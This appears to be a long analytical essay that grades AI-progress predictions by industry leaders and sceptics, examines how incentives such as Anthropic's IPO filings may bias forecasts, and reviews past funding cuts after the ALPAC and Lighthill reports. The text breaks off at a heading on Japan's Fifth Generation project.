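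Some leaders predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The company's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. That month Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought AI was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but that now "it may happen". Marcus contrasts this with Altman's claim, 13 months earlier, that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The claim about GPT-5 was an exaggeration, but the two statements are compatible because superintelligence means far more than doctoral-level skill.

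Schmidt made the best short-range prediction in the table. He thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year, and Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs of 2026. If the year is counted from July 2025, the Navier–Stokes proof came about two months after it ended. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 predicted a date about 28 years too late on a similar question.

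Hassabis set a higher bar. His test for AGI is whether a system can come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, or a theory like relativity using only what Einstein knew, rather than just prove what people have already proposed. He put this three to five years away. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, but that does not meet the test because Riemann had proposed the conjecture in 1859.

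### The 90% prediction

The most disputed of these forecasts is Amodei's claim about code. Answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the world was perhaps three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in 12 months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said people would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. He expected programmers to become more productive until AI took over those tasks too.

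He did not say whose code he meant, but the talk was about employment, so most listeners would have understood him to mean code in general. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Redwood Research tested the claim for Anthropic alone, which it considered the charitable reading. One of jessicata's readers doubted that this was charitable, since AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that produce routine software. But Anthropic's engineers had the easiest access to its tools and the most reason to use them.

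The result also depends on which code one counts. The usual measure is AI's share of merged lines, which engineers add to a shared codebase for colleagues to use or the company to possibly release. A broader measure includes every useful script, even one that somebody runs once and deletes. AI writes many of these, so the broader measure gives a higher share. Redwood Research counted merged code and excluded data that AI generates to train other AI. It included programs that people would not have bothered to write without AI, if they were the sort of thing an employee might have written.

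By this measure the prediction was wrong. In October 2025, a month after the later deadline, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines at Anthropic. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. With one-off scripts included, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than 50%, though nobody could measure it well. These estimates came partly from private conversations with employees, because Anthropic had not published a figure.

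Outside Anthropic, the prediction was much further off. A survey of senior developers in the third quarter of 2025 found that AI had assisted with 23.5% of their code on average, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. "Assisted" is a looser standard than "written", so AI presumably wrote a smaller share. Reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. A chatbot's estimates are weak evidence, but both figures are far below 90%.

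Amodei did not concede that his prediction had failed. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, which could mean the prediction had failed or succeeded. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Newspapers reported the first answer. Redwood Research was more troubled by these statements than by the original forecast, and concluded that people should not rely on Amodei's offhand remarks, even about simple facts at his own company.

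Amodei's forecast was a fairly ordinary miss. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to mean about a 65% chance within six months, which leaves about 35% for what actually happened. A sceptic who had given that outcome a 75% chance would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 in their favour. That is reason to trust Amodei's dates a little less, but far from enough to dismiss them.

AI's share of the code kept rising after the deadline. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*), though he is not a typical programmer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave the first official company-wide figure, putting Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February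 2025.

In May, the true share may have been close to 90%. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. Unless engineers were writing more code by hand than in 2024, AI must have written at least seven-eighths (87.5%) of the new total.

Even if AI wrote only 80% of lines in May, the odds that it wrote a given line had risen from even in October to four to one. At that rate, the odds would have reached nine to one, or 90%, in about September 2026. The prediction therefore probably came true at Anthropic between May and September 2026, eight to 12 months after the later deadline. Redwood Research had guessed nine to 15 months from March 2025, so its guess was either barely right or slightly too early. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted that the industry as a whole would reach 95% within five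 years, and that forecast is not yet due.

### What 90% of the code is worth

The fact that AI writes 90% of a company's code is weak evidence of how productive its engineers are. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds nine times as much, output rises tenfold. If AI replaces nine-tenths of what they would have written, output doesn't change, though they may save time. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers at a company that had reached 90% would be less than twice as productive. One reader doubted this and expected them to be at least four times as productive, because engineers at good companies check code quality before merging.

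Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, so a line of AI code was also worth less at the original deadline than it is now.

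METR (2026) lists several reasons why the volume of code could overstate the gain from AI. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same job. It may also make low-stakes programming more than 20 times as fast, which would encourage people to write programs worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal work. Researchers may write some code just because it is fun to do with AI. When METR allowed for a greater speed-up on low-stakes code, it estimated that the overall gain was a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. AI had made programmers substantially faster by 2026, but by much less than one would guess from hearing that it wrote nearly all the code.

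### The sceptics' record

Sceptics give fewer dates than company leaders do, but several of their claims are specific enough to grade.

| Who and when | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, 2024 | Musk's date of 2025 is wrong | Right |
| Marcus, 2025 | No system will solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, 2025 | Household robots will be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 | Holding, with weeks to go |
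| Marcus, on Schmidt's 2025 forecast | AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| Ed Zitron, 2024 and 2025 | Language models cannot improve much further | Wrong |
| Zitron, on Google's target | 500 million users for Gemini is absurd | Wrong, Gemini reached 750 million |
| Zitron, 2025 | OpenAI will collapse within a few years | Not yet due |
| Yann LeCun, former head of AI research at Meta | Human-level AI is about a decade away | Not yet due |

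Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on the 2024 prediction, and would have won. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also drew up ten tasks, some that ordinary people could do and some that only exceptional people could. Marcus forecast that no system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. He was right by a wide margin, and jessicata thought AI could do perhaps one.

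Marcus's more recent claim, that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks by September 2026, is doubtful. One task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably from a plain description. One of jessicata's readers thought a model from late 2025 could probably do it, though people could disagree about what counts as "reliably". Other tasks, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, plainly remain unsolved.

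Marcus was also right to doubt household robots. In September 2026 he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use was close to even 1% as productive as a person. This fits the survey respondents' record on physical tasks, which AI has been slow to master.

Marcus's worst error was dismissing Schmidt's forecast about mathematics. It matters more than his success against Musk because the outcome was much less obvious. Suppose a sceptic gives Musk's prediction a 1% chance and a more typical forecaster gives it 10%. When it fails, the likelihood ratio favours the sceptic by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one. If they give Schmidt's prediction 1% and 20% respectively, its success favours the typical forecaster by 20 to one. Marcus gave no probabilities, but "pure fantasy" implies a very low one.

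In December 2022 Marcus also predicted deaths linked to chatbots and a flood of AI-made misinformation, and he later wrote that both predictions had come true. This is his own assessment, and his misinformation prediction included no number that someone else could check. These predictions also concern what people would do with AI, so even if both were right, that would be little evidence of how well he judges the pace of AI progress.

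Zitron, a technology writer, has a much poorer record. The programmer Dan Luu found in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026) that Zitron had repeatedly claimed in 2024 and 2025 that there were fundamental reasons language models could not get better. In December 2024 Zitron wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same" as a year before. Between those two statements, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved sharply on FrontierMath.

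Luu's stronger objection is that Zitron was wrong far too often for someone who writes with such certainty. For example, Zitron wrote that somebody at Google deserved to lose their job for forecasting 500 million Gemini users, and Gemini exceeded that forecast by 50%. Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu knew of, so his record shouldn't count against more careful sceptics.

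According to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*, LeCun's main argument is that language models learn patterns in text without a working model of the physical world, and that making them larger cannot fix this. The argument sets no deadline, and success at mathematics doesn't refute it, since mathematics needs little physical understanding. His rule that AI "almost always takes longer" than people predict is easier to check. It fits driverless cars and Musk's predicted dates, but AI succeeded at mathematics decades earlier than researchers had forecast.

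Sceptics' evidence needs as much checking as their forecasts. In 2025 Marcus cited a study in which 95% of companies got little or no return from trial AI projects. *Understanding AI* found that the figure referred to custom-built tools, and that 40% of trials with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use. The study supported doubts about how quickly firms would adopt AI, but not the view that AI was useless to them.

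### Why the scorecards disagree

Todd concluded that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little progress. He found that readers would have done well if they had assumed that what leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Most public scorecards, by contrast, give the impression that leaders' predictions usually fail.

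Some of those scorecards leave out successful predictions, so they can't provide a success rate, though they are useful for checking what somebody said. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes only predictions that missed. It lists 44 statements, including six by Musk and two by Amodei. Boys Who Cried AI collects predictions that have failed or are still open.

Broader lists of predictions are also skewed towards bold claims because, as jessicata points out, people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, Marcus's was right, one was partly right and nine were wrong, eight of them because they expected too much.

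How a scorer treats predictions that come true late matters just as much. Keenable states that a prediction still fails if it comes true after its date. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) finds that executives' predictions are typically two to three years early, and adds that in business early means wrong. This rule is sensible for someone deciding what to buy this year, but it is a poor way to find out who understands the pace of progress, because it gives a forecast that was nine months early the same grade as one that was wrong altogether.

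One of the eight over-optimistic predictions on jessicata's list missed its deadline by nine months. The technologist Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and one did so in September 2026. At least two more of the eight came true, or nearly did, within a year of their deadlines. One was Amodei's prediction of 90%, if it applies to Anthropic alone, and the other was about how soon a freely downloadable Chinese model would match OpenAI's o3.

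The same adjustment changes the result at AI Forecast Ledger, where only one of five settled predictions was a hit. That one was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. Allowing an extra year and counting only Anthropic's code would raise the total to two, and a lenient reading of Altman's claim about agents would make it three. Musk and Hinton would still be wrong. Assessments of Ray Kurzweil's predictions differ even more. His admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded the same predictions and found 7%.

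Todd's assessment covers 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast, which would make anyone who habitually expects rapid progress look accurate. Intelligibberish also considers Tesla's robotaxis, for which Musk's predicted dates have slipped for years. Todd had some stake in the answer, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. Still, the cases that can be dated mostly support him. Schmidt's 12-month prediction took about 14 months to come true, and Amodei's six-month prediction took between 14 and 18 at Anthropic. Musk is the clear exception among the heads of AI companies, as 32 months have passed since he predicted AI smarter than any human within 20.

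It is unclear how to apply Todd's rule to longer forecasts. If something promised in six months takes 18, it is 12 months late, but it has also taken three times as long as promised. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI within about two years. Adding 12 months would move that to early 2028, while tripling the wait would move it to early 2031. We can't tell from the short-range record which correction is right, because none of the leaders' multi-year forecasts of AGI has reached its date yet.

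## Do organisational incentives bias predictions, and in which direction?

People often judge a company's predicted date for AGI by the company's motives, because they can't yet check the date itself. Those motives are strong. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and investors will presumably pay more if they expect powerful AI soon. But academics, safety organisations and critics also have interests, some of which favour late dates. In the best direct measurement of an incentive effect, on a public forecasting platform, the effect was typically a few percentage points. Nobody has yet measured the effect on company leaders.

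### Who gains from which date

| Group | What an early date gains them | What an early date may cost them | Likely push |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, recruits, attention | Regulation, liability | Early in publicity, mixed in formal documents |
| Venture investors | Higher valuations for companies they own | Losses if progress disappoints | Early |
| Safety organisations | Urgency, donations, influence | Credibility, if the date passes | Early |
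| Academics and public institutions | Some attention | Ridicule for a false alarm | Late |
| Critics | Very little | A reputation built on doubt | Late |
| Forecasters on scored platforms | Credit soon, if the event comes early | A penalty that arrives later | Early |

The companies' stake is the easiest to quantify. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Each extra dollar per share was therefore worth about $800 million to the company before fees. Many employees also had a personal stake. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

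Companies also have reasons to play down the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues note that AI laboratories may be reluctant to reveal how much of their research AI now does, because competitors could use the information and regulators might react to it. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", the threshold at which its safety policy calls for extra safeguards. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic's wording was literally true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. The wording may still reflect an honest judgement, since most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

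Warnings of danger can help a company too. The website The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has been a cheap way for Anthropic to stand out from its rivals. Coxon, a researcher who joined the company in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, later quit and publicly criticised the leading laboratories. His case suggests the reputation attracts recruits, though he also described the safety work there as sincere.

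The pressure on academics may be less one-sided than the table implies, because experts can look foolish either for raising a false alarm or for dismissing a danger that then arrives. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, think experts may overstate risks because people punish an unexpected failure more harshly than an unnecessary warning. But the failed predictions of the 1960s hurt AI researchers' reputations for decades, so they probably tried harder to avoid false alarms.

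Critics have an obvious incentive to be sceptical, but there is little evidence of how much it affects their forecasts. Ed Zitron seems to have kept his audience despite a long run of failed claims, as Elon Musk seems to have done despite predicting dates that were too early.

### Incentive, selection and information

If a survey found that AI company employees expect human-level AI ten years sooner than outsiders do, incentives could explain the gap, since employees may give the answer that benefits them financially. Selection could also explain it, because people who already expected AI soon are more likely to apply for these jobs. Employees may also have better information, because they work with models that the public has not seen. This advantage can be large, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model.

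An outsider should respond differently to each explanation, and in principle four dates would be enough to separate them. The figures here are invented.

| Who gives the date | Date | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 2045 | |
| Future employees, before they join | 2037 | 8 years, selection |
| The same people after a year inside, in private | 2033 | 4 years, mostly information |
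| The same people in public | 2031 | 2 years, incentive |

If the recruits were originally optimistic only by temperament, an outsider who learned all this should move their forecast from 2045 to about 2041. Taking the public date at face value would move the forecast by 14 years, while dismissing the employees' views altogether would ignore evidence that justifies a four-year shift.

The date by which a person privately expects AGI is the hardest to interpret. Someone who owns shares in an AI company and spends every day with colleagues who expect AGI soon may come to believe it sincerely. Comparing their private and public statements would then not reveal the bias, because the incentive has changed what they believe.

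Real data rarely include all four dates, but partial tests are possible.

| Evidence | If incentive dominates | If selection dominates | If information dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed errors | Too early | Too early | Close to zero |
| Private and public dates | Public dates are earlier | They match | They match |
| Joining and leaving a company | Dates move later after people leave | Dates hardly change | Dates change after people join |
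| Spending and words | Spending is more cautious | They match | They match, before outsiders can see why |

Of these, we have much evidence only on the direction of errors, which is mostly what we would expect from incentives. What company leaders predicted for the near term has tended to happen later than they said, while academic surveys put the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 decades too late. But the leaders' errors were usually much smaller, which is also consistent with their having better information. The largest recent errors came from people with little to gain financially, so financial interest can't be the main reason that forecasts of milestones went wrong.

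Some forecasts went against the forecaster's apparent interest. OpenAI expected AI to make more significant discoveries only from 2028, although an earlier date would have been better publicity and more accurate. The AI Futures Project, which wants governments to take short timelines seriously, moved its dates later during 2025. In older predictions, AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed by about two decades, but this gap is less informative because incentives, selection or information could each have produced it.

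Evidence from people who leave companies is scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until April 2024. In 2021, before he joined, his median date for AGI was 2029. It was 2027 in January 2024 and 2028 a year after he left. The shift after he left is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if company incentives push predictions earlier.

Researchers whose departures make the news usually talk about danger and say little about when human-level AI will arrive. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. If fear for their jobs or shares kept employees quiet, one would expect such warnings to come mainly from people who had left.

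### AI company employees compared with other groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares employees of the companies behind the leading models with people who have other interests. The other groups were academic economists, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the economy again under each scenario.

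The differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. The median respondent in every group, including the AI companies, expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private firms typically forecast for the medium run. Every group's median also implied a small fall in the share of adults in the labour force, consistent with an ageing population.

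These answers are much milder than some company leaders' public statements. Karger and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The contrast is only weak evidence that staff disagree with what their leaders say, because Amodei was describing a possibility rather than the middle of a range, as a median does. Unemployment can also rise without shrinking the labour force, which includes unemployed people who are looking for work.

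Economists also expected fast progress, on average giving a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. Belief in rapid improvement is therefore not confined to people who sell AI. Most of the disagreement about the long run concerned how highly capable AI would affect the economy rather than how soon it would arrive.

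Even a statistically small difference between groups can reflect a bias that matters. Suppose employees give rapid progress a 30% chance on average and economists give it 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. If the groups are the same size, group membership explains only 5² / (5² + 20²), or about 6%, of the variance in the answers, even though the employees' average probability is one and a half times the economists'. Another limitation is that the survey asked ordinary employees about the economy, so it provides only indirect evidence about the dates that chief executives give for AGI.

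Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. So an employer's interests don't dictate its employees' views, but those interests could still shift the average view.

Organisations that fund forecasting research also have interests. Open Philanthropy funded the Chicago survey, commissioned the 2019 Metaculus tournament and employed Ajeya Cotra when she wrote her biological anchors report, and it also funds work on the risks of AI. The Chicago results are hardly alarming, so there is no sign that the funding determined them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the same reasoning applies to funders with a strong view about the answer.

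### Forecasts that can pay off early

The desire for credit can distort a forecast, just as money can. Someone who predicts AGI by 2036 can be proved right in any year before then, but proved wrong only at the end of 2036. If forecasters care more about credit they receive soon, they have a reason to overstate the chance of an early arrival.

Hoga and Lehmann worked out how large the exaggeration should be for a forecaster with a Brier score. Let p be the true chance that the event happens by the deadline and e the part of that chance that falls in an early period. Let r be the extra weight the forecaster puts on an early result, so that r = 1 means a result in the early period matters twice as much. The forecaster does best by reporting

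(p + er) / (1 + er).

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2036, including a 20% chance before 2031, and cares twice as much about a score that arrives before 2031 as about a later one. The best probability to report is (0.4 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.2), or 50%. If the forecaster gave early scores no extra weight, or saw no chance of AGI before 2031, the best report would be the probability they actually believe.

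To find out whether real forecasters behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann used data from Metaculus, which awards reputation points as soon as a question has an answer. They divided the yes-or-no questions that had come due by August 2024 into two kinds. The first kind had a scheduled answer, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, and included 775 questions. The second kind, with 798 questions, concerned events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as Ukraine cutting Russia's land route to Crimea before 2024. Hoga and Lehmann studied 202 forecasters who had each answered at least 40 questions of both kinds. They compared each person's calibration on the two kinds, weighting the forecasts so that both kinds covered similar topics.

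The table shows the average forecasts that the fitted model implies.

| How often the events happened | Forecast for scheduled events | Forecast for events that could come early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The possibility of early success raised the average forecast by 3.5 percentage points when the true frequency was 30%, and by nearly nine points when it was 70%. The model uses straight lines and gives impossible results at the top of the scale, where it implies a forecast of 100.4% for events that happen 90% of the time.

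A habit of overestimating dramatic events could produce the same pattern even if forecasters didn't care about rewards. Hoga and Lehmann have some evidence against this explanation. On Metaculus questions that ask whether something will *not* happen, the forecasts were too low, as we would expect if the incentive were the cause. They argue that an ordinary cognitive bias would be unlikely to reverse with the wording. But there were few such questions, and the study was not an experiment, so the incentive explanation is probable but not certain.

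The results don't transfer directly to AGI. Only about 2% to 3% of the predictions concerned AI, and half of all the predictions looked less than four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger effect over longer periods, because a distant penalty matters less, but they could not measure it. For AI milestones, this bias can also be smaller than other errors. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in several tournaments, and lowering their forecasts to correct for impatience would have made those forecasts less accurate. Many benchmark questions ask for the best score on a fixed date, which removes the incentive.

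A platform can do the same by asking whether AGI will exist on a particular date and awarding no points until that date. This would not help with pundits and executives, who get public credit as soon as a bold prediction comes true.

### Do dates follow the money?

Some critics think predictions of AGI rise and fall with the supply of investment. In the most developed version of this argument, Belsunces Gonçalves says that venture capitalists need a story about an enormous future market because they back companies that have no profits yet. On this account, a vague promise suits them better than a precise one because different investors can read different hopes into it, and its promoters can revise it after a disappointment. The money it attracts makes the promise look credible, and more investors hurry to join because they think the opportunity is about to close.

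This plausibly explains why AGI promises attract money, but it doesn't show that funding determines the predicted dates. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the paper as theoretical and bases it on a selection of statements and documents from AGI's promoters. The paper doesn't compare the dates of predictions and funding rounds, or examine leaders who gave cautious forecasts while raising money.

The historical record only partly supports the argument. Researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, just as investment surged, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Few researchers seem to have put a date on human-level AI during the boom of the 1980s, when investors were mostly funding expert systems. Shane Legg and Ray Kurzweil have each stuck to one predicted year for more than two decades, through several booms and busts. Kokotajlo and Lifland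 moved their dates later in 2025 while OpenAI's valuation climbed, though neither was raising venture capital.

A proper test would record every date a company leader gives for human-level AI and check whether the dates get earlier in the months before a funding round and later afterwards. It would also need to account for new models, since companies tend to raise money just after a technical success. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

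### Statements made under legal liability

Company filings offer a possible check on publicity, because a false statement in one can be expensive. A US company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets buyers sue the directors and everyone who signed the document if it misstated an important fact or was misleading because it left one out.

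U.S. law gives a company preparing to list good reason to describe every danger it can think of and leave out its most optimistic forecasts. Listed companies have some legal protection for their forecasts, but the U.S. Code excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that the remaining defence is to accompany forecasts with warnings. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the Commission that the exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in these offerings.

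Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and its two amendments illustrate this. Zinner compared how the three versions treat the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of that doubling.

| Date of filing | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
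| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The final change came five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. In the third version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so the company first disclosed the decision where it had the most legal reason to do so.

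Legal liability makes it very likely that Anthropic did reach this determination, but gives much less support to the forecast behind it. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them. If the models disappoint, investors would probably struggle to show that anyone lied.

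The direction of the incentive is also unclear. A lawyer would want the company to mention an acceleration that humans may find hard to control because it is a risk, but an investor hoping for rapid growth would also like to read about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the first version that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

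Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's SEC filing exaggerates or understates the dangers. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO* (2026) emphasises the length of the warnings and the phrase "existential risk to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down considerably and tried to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since most of a long list of risks may be routine. The State of AI suggests that warnings in a prospectus deserve more trust than warnings in publicity because the company is legally liable for them. That is only partly right, because the law gives companies a reason to include warnings whether or not they take them seriously.

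The same documents let us compare what Anthropic says with what it spends. Anthropic had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter, and nearly seven times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, when it went from a profit of $974 million the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million.

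Executives who privately expected AI to stall would be unlikely to sign such contracts. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. But a company that expected demand for its existing products to keep multiplying would need the computing power even if human-level AI were decades away, so the spending doesn't indicate when it will arrive. Outside shareholders will also bear much of the loss if the bet fails.

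### How far to discount an interested claim

The Metaculus study provides good evidence that rewards can inflate forecasts. Nobody has shown that company leaders announce earlier dates than they privately believe, or estimated how much earlier. The most useful new evidence would be private forecasts that companies recorded at the time and published later, or a survey that followed people from before they joined an AI company until after they left.

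When a company has a motive to claim that AGI is near, it is sensible to give the claim less weight. For example, an outsider might think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and a company then announces that it will. If the company would make that announcement 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the outsider's estimate should rise to about 27%. If the company is equally likely to make it either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 20%. The estimate should fall below 20% only if the company is more likely to make the claim when it is false, perhaps because a company whose research is going badly has a greater need to impress investors.

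## What has it cost funders to believe or to dismiss such predictions?

Funders who believe too soon that human-level AI is near may pay for research that can't yet succeed, while those who dismiss such predictions for too long may underfund work that turns out to matter. Governments have made both kinds of mistake with AI research, though the researchers they paid had usually promised something much narrower than human-level AI.

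### The machine translation report of 1966

From the mid-1950s, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid researchers to make computers translate Russian scientific papers. The eventual goal was English indistinguishable from an American scientist's writing. In a 1954 demonstration, Georgetown University and IBM produced readable translations of a few simple sentences. Ten years later, programs did worse on ordinary scientific text, and one translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

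In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies. John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years, and found that no machine could yet translate general scientific text without human help. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations. Human editing improved the text but used up most of the savings.

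| Method | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Government staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force machine translation with human editing | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, which used part-time specialists | $16 |

The comparison is approximate because the last price is for English words and the others are for Russian words. There was also no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 registered and no requests for a full-time one.

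In *ALPAC*, a history of the report, Hutchins (1996) thinks the agencies actually spent $12 million to $13 million on American machine translation research. The report's larger figure seems to include a lot of computer equipment, and even the committee's own $59,000 budget. Whichever figure is right, the government had little to gain, because it spent less than $20 million a year on translation. A system that cut that by a tenth would have saved under $2 million a year. Hutchins objects that the committee considered only American scientists and agencies, and ignored what translation could be worth to business.

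Researchers did not need to promise human-level AI to win this money, but translation was harder than it looked. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, concluded that a machine would have to "understand" a text to translate it adequately. The agencies may therefore have unknowingly funded a goal that required something close to general intelligence.

Missed promises helped cause the cuts, but many came before the report. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the agencies had been losing hope and reducing their spending for four or five years. According to Hutchins, projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown's received no money after 1963. The director of the Georgetown project, Ross Macdonald, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against the idea. He then predicted "freely usable machine translation"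 within four or five years.

The committee wanted some research on language to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the average of $2 million a year the agencies had spent on machine translation and related work. According to a letter printed with the report, officials feared people would read the report as a reason to stop supporting this research too.

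### The Lighthill report of 1973

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Lighthill's report was the basis for the government's decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

In this case, some researchers had promised human-level AI. Lighthill mentioned letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to compare such predictions with the field's past results, which he considered disappointing. But in Michie's 1972 poll, 42% of computer scientists expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years.

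Missed promises therefore seem to have been a cause of the British cuts, though the government could have had other reasons for accepting Lighthill's advice. Their role in the United States is less clear. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, also reduced its AI funding in the early 1970s, but a law called the Mansfield Amendment had required it to favour work with a military purpose over basic research. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson thinks that overall funding held up because government and industry expected useful applications. He calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes", although other histories place the first "AI winter" in the same years.

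### Japan's Fifth Generation project

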